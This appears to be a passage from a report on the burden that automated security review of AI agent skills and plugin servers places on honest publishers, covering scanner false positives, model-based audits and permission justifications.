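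ClawHub's checks are automatic, so review can take little work when everything goes well. The standard publishing workflow for plugins waits up to 30 minutes for the checks to finish. But a release can fail because a check timed out, which may not be the publisher's fault. ClawHub also currently rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect them.

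False alarms are a bigger burden on honest publishers. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, if a scanner flags a release as malicious, the publisher should download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. A serious finding can hide a publisher's listings until someone resolves it, and the marketplace lifts the hold if it confirms a false positive. ClawHub also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers. It can warn an account and, if the signs persist, act against it, both automatically. An honest publisher can appeal, but has to find the time.

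How often a marketplace wrongly blocks a server depends on which weaknesses it treats as grounds for blocking. If a marketplace had blocked all 127 servers that Kraishan's scanner flagged for over-broad access, nearly 100 of those blocks would have been wrong. Kraishan recommends automatic blocking only for weaknesses that the scanner identifies reliably, such as unpinned dependencies. For over-broad access, a second program should trace what the code does with the permission before a person reviews it.

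The problem remains when a language model does the audit. Guo and colleagues ran the same audit on the same 20 skills with eight models. The share that needed further review ranged from 5% with the most lenient models to 45% with the strictest, so a publisher's extra work could depend on which model the marketplace used. The audits were quick, averaging between 19 seconds and under five minutes per skill. The main burden is the human time needed to deal with the results.

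Asking every publisher to justify every permission would probably drive some away. AgentBound asked the maintainers of 96 popular servers to check a short list of capabilities, and 71 never replied. They might have answered if their listing had depended on it, but some volunteers would have given up the listing instead.

A marketplace could limit the burden by asking for a justification only when a skill has a risky combination of access. Nearly half the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample scored zero for exposure, and these would usually need no justification. If a skill uses both a password and the network, its author would have to say what the password is for and where the data goes. An honest author can do this in a sentence or two, and a reviewer can compare the answer with the code.
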